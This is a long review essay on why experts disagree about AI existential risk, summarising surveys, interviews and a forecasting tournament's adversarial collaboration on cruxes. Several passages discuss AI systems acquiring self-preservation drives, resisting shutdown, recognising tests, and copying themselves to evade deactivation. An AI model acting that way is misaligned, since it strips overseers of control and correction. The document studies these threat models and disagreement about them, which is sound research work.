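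The orthogonality thesis sounds odd to people who hold this view and obvious to people who start from decision theory. The evidence for the view comes mainly from human beings, whose abilities and values developed together. Language models learn from human writing, so they may acquire some human values along with human abilities. But Carlsmith's distinction between knowing what is good and caring about it still applies. AI also already beats people at mathematics while making mistakes a child would not make, which suggests that abilities can be more uneven in machines than in people.

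### How far a person's field explains their view

Some sceptics think people who worry about AI risk lack engineering experience. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, made this argument in an interview with the French newspaper Libération (Cerf, 2026, *Michael I. Jordan on AI*), where he called superintelligence "a science-fiction term". He said that many of the young people who discuss it at AI companies come from philosophy or the humanities and have never worked at large companies that make real products for real people. This may well be true of many of them, but it is not true of Christiano, who ran a technical team at OpenAI, or of Hinton.

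In the podcast study, Koçak and colleagues found that speakers with technical jobs in industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI. They were not clearly more likely to reach optimistic ones; mostly, they were more neutral. Industry leaders were both less pessimistic and more optimistic than academics. These results cover every topic the guests discussed, including jobs and relationships, so they may not hold for existential risk alone. They also cannot show whether building products makes people calmer, calmer people choose to build products, or employees prefer not to criticise their industry on a popular podcast.

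Hinton and LeCun are a better test because their backgrounds are similar. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio for their work on neural networks. Yet Hinton's estimates of the danger are among the higher ones, while LeCun has no concerns about extinction. Their shared field may explain why both think about trained networks more than about ideal decision makers, but it cannot explain why only LeCun expects people to stay in control of those networks.

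## Whether sceptics are unfamiliar with the arguments

LeCun knows the argument for AI risk, since he publicly debated instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio in 2019. Most AI researchers have spent far less time on it. People concerned about AI risk often suspect that sceptics disagree only because they have missed steps in the argument, and would be persuaded if somebody explained them.

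### Inferential distance

One theory behind this suspicion is inferential distance, which Yudkowsky (2007) describes in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* as the gap, in steps of reasoning, between what a listener already knows or accepts and the conclusion a speaker wants them to reach. Yudkowsky thinks people badly underestimate it. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists learn early how often simple theories have succeeded. Someone without that education finds the remark only mildly interesting and decides that the biologist is too attached to his own ideas, while the biologist decides that the listener is stupid. Yudkowsky says that explainers in this position usually go back one step in the argument when they need to go back two or more.

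He blames evolution for the mistake. He says our ancestors lived in bands of at most 200 people who all had the same background knowledge, so a person who found an oasis could tell the others where it was without explaining why water was useful. This is a guess about prehistory, but the rest of the theory doesn't depend on it.

If people are sceptical about AI risk mainly because they have missed steps in the argument, those who know the argument least should be the most sceptical. A good explanation should make them more concerned, and it should affect them more than people who already know the argument. It should also be rare for someone to learn the whole argument and still reject it.

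A listener may not accept a step in an argument because they have never heard it, or because they have heard it and think it is false. More explanation helps only in the first case. The theory of inferential distance also assumes that the speaker is right. Evolution is true, so a biologist only has to explain it better, but an astrologer could blame inferential distance for failing to persuade people too.

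### Field's survey of AI experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) checked whether sceptical experts know less about AI safety. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of the safety researchers who responded came from one fellowship in Cambridge, under which Field did the study. People who already found the subject interesting may have been more willing to answer.

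Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning, and how far they agreed with nine statements. Their answers formed two clusters. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who thought AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think people could always turn it off and the risks were overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation also tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe.

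These are clusters of opinions, and the experts do not divide neatly into two camps. In all, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

The table gives average agreement with five of the statements, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

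| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
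| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers about self-preservation fit poorly with the theory that sceptics have missed steps in the argument. Academics and people in industry agreed with the self-preservation statement nearly as much as safety researchers did. The statement is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, yet most people in those two groups hardly knew the term. Some had evidently met the idea under another name or worked it out for themselves. The groups differed much more on whether people could turn such a system off.

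In Field's survey, 21% of the experts said they knew instrumental convergence well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. Because the results combine "never heard of it" with "heard of it", they don't show how many had never heard of it. Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of it, and people often repeat the error.

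The 63% is still a large share, but experts do not know every term in their own field. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a basic idea in machine-learning theory. Few people would conclude that this makes them unfit to judge a machine-learning system.

### Does knowing the terms make people worry?

People who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Field calls the link between unfamiliarity and lower concern strong, but a correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

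Even this weak relationship may not mean that learning the term makes people more concerned. The sample includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their job and often took it because they were already worried. The shares Field gives for each occupation fit a total of 86 people, and the safety researchers' averages are all exact sevenths, so probably only seven of them rated the statements.

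The seven safety researchers could be enough to produce most of the correlation. Suppose they scored 2.5 points higher than everyone else on familiarity with instrumental convergence, which Field measured from 0 to 4, and suppose the scores had a standard deviation of 1.3. Both numbers are assumptions, but they fit the published percentages fairly well. Combined with the gap in the table between safety researchers and the rest, they give a correlation of about −0.20, even if familiarity made no difference to anyone outside safety research. Rerunning the analysis without the safety researchers would show how much of the correlation remains.

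A milder version of the same problem affects the other respondents. Their scepticism may be the cause of their unfamiliarity, since an academic who finds the argument silly after ten minutes has little reason to read further and learn its technical terms.

Field also ran an experiment in which each respondent read one of four short passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. This is in principle a better test because it controls who reads what. Three passages were warnings: one by Russell about alignment, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy about dangerous technologies in general, and one from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's account of how quickly AI might advance. The fourth, a WIRED article about preventing the misuse of AI, did not mention AGI or extinction and served as a baseline.

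Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, and one excerpt is unlikely to persuade sceptics if they really are a dozen steps away from the conclusion.

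Field draws two conclusions that are somewhat at odds. One is that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises. The other is that people hold coherent worldviews that are hard to change, whatever they read. Some of the written comments fit the second better, because the respondents understood what they had read and objected to the reasoning. One complained that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph when progress might plateau. Another compared it to the books of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who predicted human-level AI from the growth of computing power.

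### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates's *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* describes interviews Gates held with 97 researchers in February and March 2022. In each interview, which lasted 40 to 60 minutes, Gates presented arguments for AI risk and discussed the researcher's reactions. Gates chose 92 of the researchers from people who had submitted papers to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. The interviews are now mainly of historical interest because they took place before ChatGPT, when GPT-3 was a natural example of impressive AI.

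About three quarters of the interviewees had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Gates described an AI chief executive given incomplete instructions, then asked them whether it was true that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 of the 95 who answered called this argument valid and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 said both.

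Those who disagreed usually gave one of these reasons:

- Developers will solve such problems in the normal course of their work.
- People have alignment problems too, and society copes.
- Companies will test systems before releasing them and catch the faults.
- Nobody will design an objective that leads to this.
- Alignment does not have to be perfect.

Gates also asked whether such a system would have an incentive to prevent people from shutting it off, and interviewees were again divided. The most common objections were that designers would choose an objective that created no such incentive, and that people or other AI systems would be monitoring it. Seventeen interviewees said at some point that they worried more about people misusing AI.

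All of these people had just heard the argument from someone who knew it well, so their objections were replies to it. A concerned reader might still say that they had missed a further step, such as that testing is little help against a system that recognises tests. But a sceptic could answer that step too, and the two would then be having an ordinary argument about premises.

People who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were only slightly more sympathetic to the arguments, and 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment before. This suggests that explanation can help, since newcomers could follow the reasoning and accept it within an hour. They may not have gone on to expect an existential catastrophe, though, because a person can accept that misaligned systems are dangerous and still think that people will cope.

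Five or six months later, Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is impressive for a single conversation. But Gates asked for a yes or no, and "a lasting effect" could mean a new respect for the problem, a new interest in timelines or a firmer belief that the concern was unfounded. The follow-up also had no comparison group of researchers who had talked to Gates about something else.

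Newcomers do not appear to have changed their minds more than others, as they should have if missed steps in the argument were the main obstacle. The correlation between having heard of AI safety and reporting a change of mind during the interview was −0.06, and for AI alignment it was −0.02, both close to zero. Gates thought the interviews might have had a more lasting effect on newcomers but found it hard to tell, and concluded that one cannot really predict who will change their mind. The data are poor, because Gates tended not to ask people whether they had changed their minds if it seemed unlikely.

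Among 67 people, those at better-ranked universities tended to be more sympathetic to the arguments (a correlation of 0.37), which suggests that concern is not limited to people who could not succeed in mainstream research. But Gates tested many correlations without correcting for multiple comparisons, so some will be due to chance.

### Which explanations researchers prefer

The problem may be the explanations themselves. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns asked roughly 28 researchers, chosen at random from people who had published at three machine-learning conferences, to go through eight introductions to AI risk. The researchers rated how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was.

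Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*, which argues from the way large systems differ from small ones, ranked highest. Gates's own talk about the interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman addressed to researchers who work on language came next, and Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI ranked last. The researchers' comments partly explain this ranking. Several wanted to hear from AI researchers and see empirical evidence, and they disliked philosophical approaches, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

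This result is unexpected under the theory of inferential distance. Carlsmith sets out his premises one by one, roughly as Yudkowsky advises, and does so more carefully than almost anyone, yet the researchers liked his talk least. But Yudkowsky also says that an explanation must start from what the audience already accepts. Steinhardt starts from physics, traffic jams and the history of machine learning, while Carlsmith asks the listener to imagine systems that do not exist yet.

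Gates and Burns measured how much people liked each reading, but not how far it changed their views of existential risk. A commenter on their post pointed out that the popular pieces were less insistent about extinction than the unpopular ones, so Steinhardt may have done well partly because he asked people to believe less. The ranking is also rough, because everyone got the readings in the same order with the authors' names attached, and the gap between first and second place (5.7 against 5.4 out of 7) could easily be chance. Another commenter objected to the exercise's apparent premise that the arguments were correct and only the framing needed work.

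### Sceptics who had done the reading

Sceptics who know the argument well are the hardest to explain by unfamiliarity. Trötzmüller (2022), in *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, looked for such sceptics among effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists consider AI one of the most important problems, so sceptics in the movement hear the case for AI risk from their friends. Trötzmüller advertised in the movement's online groups and interviewed 22 people who either thought it implausible that AI could cause human extinction by itself or believed that the movement overrated AI safety.

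Nine in ten of the sceptics Trötzmüller interviewed had spent at least 10 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety, and 40% had spent at least 100. Trötzmüller himself had spent about 150. A quarter of the interviewees worked with AI professionally, and another fifth did so as a small part of their job.

Some of their objections were technical. One interviewee argued that a machine-learning system learns only from what affects its score, so it could not learn to avoid being switched off unless being switched off lowered its score in training. Another thought that a system would need to practise on millions of people to learn to deceive them, and that nobody could simulate enough human minds for this. Others doubted that intelligence brings much power when even weather models cannot predict far ahead. These objections may be mistaken, but raising them requires some knowledge of training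 or forecasting.

Other objections concerned the people making the arguments and the evidence they offered, rather than a missing step. In the later part of Trötzmüller's collection, one interviewee said that AI safety looked like a cult around Yudkowsky, and another wondered how far to trust AI researchers who say their own problem is the most important one. Several wanted examples of AI that had already gone wrong. One complained of being given analogies about paperclips, when climate science has equations, and asked for fewer short stories.

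Trötzmüller thought that some interviewees reasoned well and that others relied on arguments whose refutations they had never come across. Unfamiliarity therefore explained part of the scepticism he heard. A few of the objections have also become less plausible since then, such as one person's certainty that a computer would never give a reasonable answer of its own to a complex question.

Trötzmüller chose people for their scepticism, so his interviews show that some people study AI risk for 100 hours and remain unconvinced, but not how common this is. Most of these sceptics were not technical experts. Trötzmüller did not change his own position during the conversations either. He had listened to 22 sceptics, so unfamiliarity with their case is not a plausible explanation.

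### An evening at Harvard

The clearest support for the theory comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models are easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought at the start and end.

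About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered both surveys. The main question was how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming nobody does much to hold AI companies back. People chose one of seven probability ranges. The median answer rose from the range centred on 50% to the one centred on 70%.

That makes the change sound larger than it was. The average rose by only about 6 percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median jumped because enough people in the middle crossed from one range to the next. Behind the average, however, there was a marked difference between newcomers and people who knew the subject:

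| How much people had heard before | People | Moved up | No change | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

This is what the theory predicts. Of those who had heard only a little, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the self-described experts did. The 20% of experts who lowered theirs were two people, too few to show that experts in general become less worried. Most of the experts probably heard no argument they hadn't already taken into account, so they had no reason to change their estimates.

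At the start of the evening, however, people who had heard little about AI risk gave about the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal, so unfamiliarity had not made them sceptical. By the end, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates. If the more knowledgeable listeners had the better-informed view, the newcomers' estimates may have become too high. The newcomers had also become more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after roughly an hour with one persuasive speaker.

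The Harvard event provides little evidence about sceptics. Its attendees had chosen to hear a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They gave AI catastrophe even odds before the talk and higher odds after it, whereas the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%.

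The study has other limitations. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, and although the polling was anonymous, some people may have raised their estimates because they knew what he hoped for. Kestin and Soares also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might well have underrated what they knew before. That would make newcomers appear more persuadable than they were. And since no sceptic gave a matching talk, the results cannot show whether people were persuaded by a good argument or by hearing any confident case for the first time.

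### How much unfamiliarity explains

Field's figures give a rough upper limit on how much unfamiliarity with instrumental convergence could explain. Among people who knew the concept at least fairly well, 29% thought that future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest. If the whole difference were due to knowledge, and the rest learned the concept and responded as the first group had, agreement in the full sample would fall from 37% to 29%, so more than three quarters of the people who hold this view would still hold it.

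Another of Field's comparisons suggests a larger role for unfamiliarity. Scalable oversight studies how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Of those who knew the term well or fairly well, 15% thought that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those who did not. If we again assume, generously, that familiarity explains the whole difference, overall agreement would fall from 35% to 15% if everyone knew the term. The true effects are probably smaller in both comparisons, because some of the difference comes from worried people going into safety research.

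Unfamiliarity therefore seems to matter most for people who have never thought seriously about whether an AI system could resist being switched off, and for those who know the argument only from films. An hour of explanation can change what such people believe, at least for a while, but their number may be falling. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers were far more engaged with AI's present effects on society than with existential risk. The research programme also judged that the language of existential risk had spread well beyond Silicon Valley, so many of these researchers have presumably heard the case and decided that other problems matter more.

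Unfamiliarity explains little of the scepticism among people who have studied the argument. Carlsmith's reviewers still disagreed enormously after reading the same report. In the 2023 study, whose organisers deliberately brought together people who disagreed, eight weeks of argument barely moved the sceptics. A new explanation may still persuade people like these, but they can already say which premise they reject, and anyone who wants to persuade them will have to defend that premise.

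## What happened when both sides argued for eight weeks

The eight weeks of argument in 2023 followed an earlier attempt. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Experts and superforecasters estimated the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and other causes. They discussed the questions in teams and were given incentives to share persuasive arguments.

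The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the chance of a wider category of AI catastrophe at 12%. The median superforecaster's figures were 0.38% and 2.13%. Experts gave higher figures than superforecasters for every extinction risk, but the gap was much larger for AI. Neither group persuaded the other much, although they often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years.

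*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, quotes several people who thought the tournament had been a poor test of persuasion. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never heard the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months' discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too little even for a smart person. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also admitted he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, and was unprepared to argue with them. Damien Laird complained that team members posted fewer comments and messages as the months passed.

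If these critics were right, a smaller group with more time and better guides should have come closer to agreement. The institute convened such a group in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024. A journal version, Rosenberg's *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), appeared in *Risk Analysis*.

### How the study worked

The study was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and say in advance what evidence would change their own. The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI risk. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. The researchers wanted the concerned group to be people likely to put the risk of existential catastrophe above 10%. They started with recommendations from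 staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and chose AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI.

Everyone forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse beginning before 2100 and lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy producing less than $1 trillion a year.

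The sceptics had extra preparation. The researchers asked them to read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays, and most of them attended three question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. The two sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other side, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these hour-long calls and stepped in on the forum a few times when people became combative.

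The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the equivalent of two working weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Alexander's complaint therefore hardly applies to the sceptics. If either group engaged too little, it was the concerned group, though they had less to read and already knew the case for AI risk.

### Could each side state the other's case?

In a survey at the end, participants listed what they thought were the three best arguments on each side. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, that theories without real examples deserve little weight, and that people will probably manage to control AI. The concerned group listed much the same points when they summarised the sceptics' case. The sceptics correctly reported that the concerned group thought alignment was technically hard,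 progress was fast, instrumental convergence was likely and developers had incentives to be careless.

The sceptics also argued that 2100 is too soon for AI this dangerous, and that nobody has good evidence that AI will want to harm large numbers of people. Neither argument has its own entry in the researchers' list of what the concerned group took the sceptics to be saying, although one concerned participant praised the argument about slow adoption. These omissions matter because the researchers think the two groups differ mainly over how soon AI will far exceed human abilities and how likely it is to develop dangerous goals.

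Rosenberg and colleagues judged the summaries themselves. They call the results "moderate evidence" against misunderstanding in one place and "strong evidence" in another. "Moderate" seems fairer, because summarising an opponent's argument in a sentence is not a very hard test, and some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them. But the study makes it hard to explain the disagreement by saying that people had never heard the other side's reasons.

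### Who moved, and why

The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two medians had initially differed by a factor of 333 in odds. The sceptics' odds rose by a factor of 1.2, and the concerned group's fell by a factor of 1.33. The sceptics' average forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46% because those with the highest estimates lowered them.

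With 11 people in a group, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. In the concerned group, the same person held that position at the beginning and the end. They lowered their forecast from 25% to 20% because people had taken AI risk more seriously that spring than expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to respond. The whole shift in the group's median therefore came from one person reacting to the news rather than to the sceptics' arguments.

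Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and none of the concerned participants raised theirs. Three of the six mentioned policy or public reactions, including one who dropped from 60% to 30%, partly because leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the danger. A fourth, who had compared AI with the arrival of modern humans, went from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding that other human species had fared less badly than expected. A fifth went from 65% to 55%, partly because discussion on the forum had made it seem more likely that AI could take over and leave people alive. The sixth gave no reason.

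Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them. Another changed a number only to correct a typing error. One sceptic went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about a period when AI would be taking control but would not yet be clearly superior to people. Another, who had forecast 0.2%, answered a series of questions from Carlsmith and halved the forecast because the answers implied a risk about a hundred times lower than 0.2%.

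A third sceptic had started at 0.000001%. They saw a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, almost certainly upwards. They took this as a sign that the forecast was already too low and multiplied it by ten. Later they multiplied it by ten again, with "very little in the way of logic". The original number cannot have meant much if the sceptic could raise it a hundredfold this casually.

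### Measuring a crux

The researchers also wanted to know what would change people's minds by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions. They gave most of these questions about ten minutes per person and a few about an hour.

An event can be alarming and still be a poor crux if it almost certainly won't happen. The researchers therefore scored each question by its value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. Let U be the event that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, and C the event that the crux happens. The formula is:

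VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D measures the distance between a new probability, q, and an old one, p:

D(q, p) = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, with logarithms to base 10. It is based on scoring a forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. D is how much better a person who holds the new probability expects it to score than the old one. The researchers used logarithms because they thought a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

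In one of the report's examples, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the person's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of these, weighted by their chances, is 25%, as Bayes' rule requires. The distances are 0.0536 for the large fall and 0.0025 for the small rise, so:

VOI = 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 = 0.0127

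Suppose an oracle told this person whether the catastrophe would happen. Their estimate would become 100% or 0%, and the value of information would be 0.244, so the crux is worth about 5% of the oracle's answer. The best question in the study was worth 5.3% or more of the oracle's answer for at least half of the concerned participants, and 9.5% or more for at least half of the sceptics.

These percentages overstate how open to persuasion the sceptics expected to be. Someone at 0.1% already feels nearly certain, so even the oracle is worth only 0.0034 to them, about a seventieth of its value to someone at 25%. Someone at 0.1% also cannot consistently expect a large change, because if they saw more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, their present estimate would have to be higher than 0.1%.

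### Why the best shared crux would settle so little

A question can teach both people something and still leave them as far apart as before. The researchers used a second measure, value of discrimination, for how much closer two people should be once they know the answer. They measured a disagreement between probabilities a and b by adding the distances in both directions:

J = D(a, b) + D(b, a)

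The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the average disagreement afterwards:

VOD = J now − [p × J if C + (1 − p) × J if not C]

Here p is a compromise between the two people's probabilities for the crux, which the researchers calculated from the geometric mean of their odds. A positive result means the two should end up closer together, and a negative one means they should end up further apart.

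The best shared crux was whether an evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves without help, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside a controlled environment. The researchers named METR, then called ARC Evals, but a similar organisation would count. Of the 121 ways to pair a sceptic with a concerned participant, some version of this question was the best crux for 49. The report works through the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael:

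| | Chance of the finding | Risk now | Risk if the evaluator finds it | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake, sceptic | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael, concerned | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in percentage points | – | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

The compromise probability that the evaluator finds the capabilities is 22.2%. J, the measure of disagreement, is 0.49 now, and would be 0.70 if the evaluator found them and 0.40 if not. The probability-weighted average of those two values is 0.47, so learning the answer should remove about 5% of the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as narrowing the 22.7-point gap by 1.2 percentage points, although averaging the two possible gaps directly gives a reduction of only about 1.0 point.

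Resolving the crux would narrow the gap only if the evaluator found none of these capabilities, because Yael would then become less worried. If it did find them, both Yael and Blake would become more worried, but Yael's worry would increase much more, so the gap would widen. Blake's estimate would hardly change either way.

Blake and Yael also expect the gap between their estimates to change differently. Yael's probabilities imply that Yael's estimate will average 22.9% afterwards and Blake's will stay near 0.2%, so the gap will not shrink on average. Blake thinks the finding is less likely, and therefore expects Yael's estimate to fall to an average of about 21%. Neither can expect their own estimate to change on average, only the other's. A crux would have to be a question on which they make very different predictions, and whose answer would change at least one person's estimate a lot.

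Some pairs came closer to this. Flint, a sceptic, gave the finding a 1% chance, and Riley, who was concerned, gave it 55%. Learning the answer was expected to close 23% of their disagreement. For many pairs it would close none, and a few would end up further apart. Some concerned participants thought the finding would be good news, because it would mean evaluators were doing their jobs well and had caught the danger in time.

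One sceptic, James, objected that the models might only barely have the three abilities, and that the finding would probably prompt people to work harder on safety. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought that one requirement was much harder than the others for models that need specialised hardware, and that meeting it would take a team of human engineers. An evaluator could therefore find a lot of worrying behaviour that didn't meet the conditions the forecasters had agreed on.

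### What each side wanted to see

The groups disagreed about which events mattered and how likely they were. The table gives each group's median probability that an event would happen by 2030, and its median probability of catastrophe if the event happened. The starting medians were 25% and 0.10%. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Chance: concerned | Chance: sceptics | Risk if it happens: concerned | Risk if it happens: sceptics |
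|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1.0% |
| Median tournament superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1.0% |
| Top superforecasters expect, with over 90% probability, technology able to cause extinction by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0.75% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.10% |
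| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 2% | 0.10% |
| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.20% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median sceptic's estimate. This makes sense if the sceptic never thought misaligned AI was likely to kill everyone, and it means better arguments about alignment would do little to persuade the sceptics. They cared more about technology that could kill everyone, because they considered it one of the hardest steps to extinction. Evidence about such technology would not change the median concerned person's estimate.

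Some popular topics mattered to neither group. The median person on each side would not change their estimate if the US economy grew by an average of 4% a year, or if the government required companies to test AI before using it. Transformative growth, meaning a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%, had more effect, but participants disagreed about what it would show. Ten of the 22 thought such growth by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful and dangerous, and others that people could control powerful AI.

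The sceptics asked for demonstrations, but four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence would not change the median person's risk estimate on either side. Ume, who was in the concerned group, thought such examples would be easy to produce. Evidence that models could survive and spread outside a laboratory would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only to 1%, compared with the concerned group's starting median of 25%.

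In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues describe another search for questions that would change minds about AI risk. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, who produced 75 questions. Better cruxes than those in the 2023 study may well exist, but it would be surprising if a single question settled most of such a large disagreement.

### Slow change and displaced species

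When the participants explained their forecasts, many of their differences were about how to reason in general. The sceptics trusted long theoretical arguments less than the other side did. Blake said on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory", unless the theory rests on something as solid as mathematics. The sceptics also thought that a complicated world usually changes slowly, because people need time to build a technology, sell it and learn to use it, and they react when it becomes dangerous. So the death of everyone within 77 years seemed extremely unlikely to them.

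The concerned group started from what happens when a cleverer species arrives. Humans drove many large mammals to extinction on most continents, usually without hating them. Teshi, a member of the group, expected very capable AI to shape the planet to its own aims, much as people have. On this view, there would have to be a special reason for humans to survive once machines are much more capable than people.

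Blake replied that people kill the cockroaches in their homes, but nobody tries to hunt down every cockroach on Earth, and most live nowhere near a house. This example weakens the claim that a more powerful species will deliberately wipe out a weaker one. It is less reassuring about extinction as a side effect, because people destroy many species by using the land they live on. Humans are also much easier to find than cockroaches and much more capable of getting in the way.

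Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. A sceptic could say that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and ask for strong evidence that this is about to end. A concerned person could reply that humans have never lived alongside anything smarter than themselves and ask why they should expect to survive it. Neither comparison is obviously the right one. One participant lowered an estimate after looking again at other human species, which shows that evidence can at least change what people conclude from the comparison they have chosen.

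### Peers as a crux

Apart from the growth question, which runs to 2070, each group's most informative question was about people like its own members. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would put AI extinction risk at 5% or more by 2030. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five alignment researchers, including Christiano, Soares and Ngo, would say that they had halved their estimates. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the second question would not change their forecasts if the researchers said this.

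Rosenberg and colleagues suggest two explanations. People may defer to colleagues and friends, or they may treat a colleague's change of mind as a sign that important new information has appeared. The researchers think the second is more likely. A superforecaster who learned that most superforecasters now gave 5% could reasonably infer that something had convinced people who reason in a similar way. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, so the question was also close to asking whether they expected to change their own minds.

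Shared information cannot explain everything, because alignment researchers would also have reasons for changing their minds. Gus, a sceptic, wrote that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if they did not convince him now, he might not follow them if they later changed their minds. He would want to know why they had changed. Philosophers of disagreement would say that the sceptics mostly did not treat these researchers as epistemic peers. The concerned group gave more weight to the other side's authorities. Its median risk estimate was 28% if the superforecasters became worried and about 17% if they did not.

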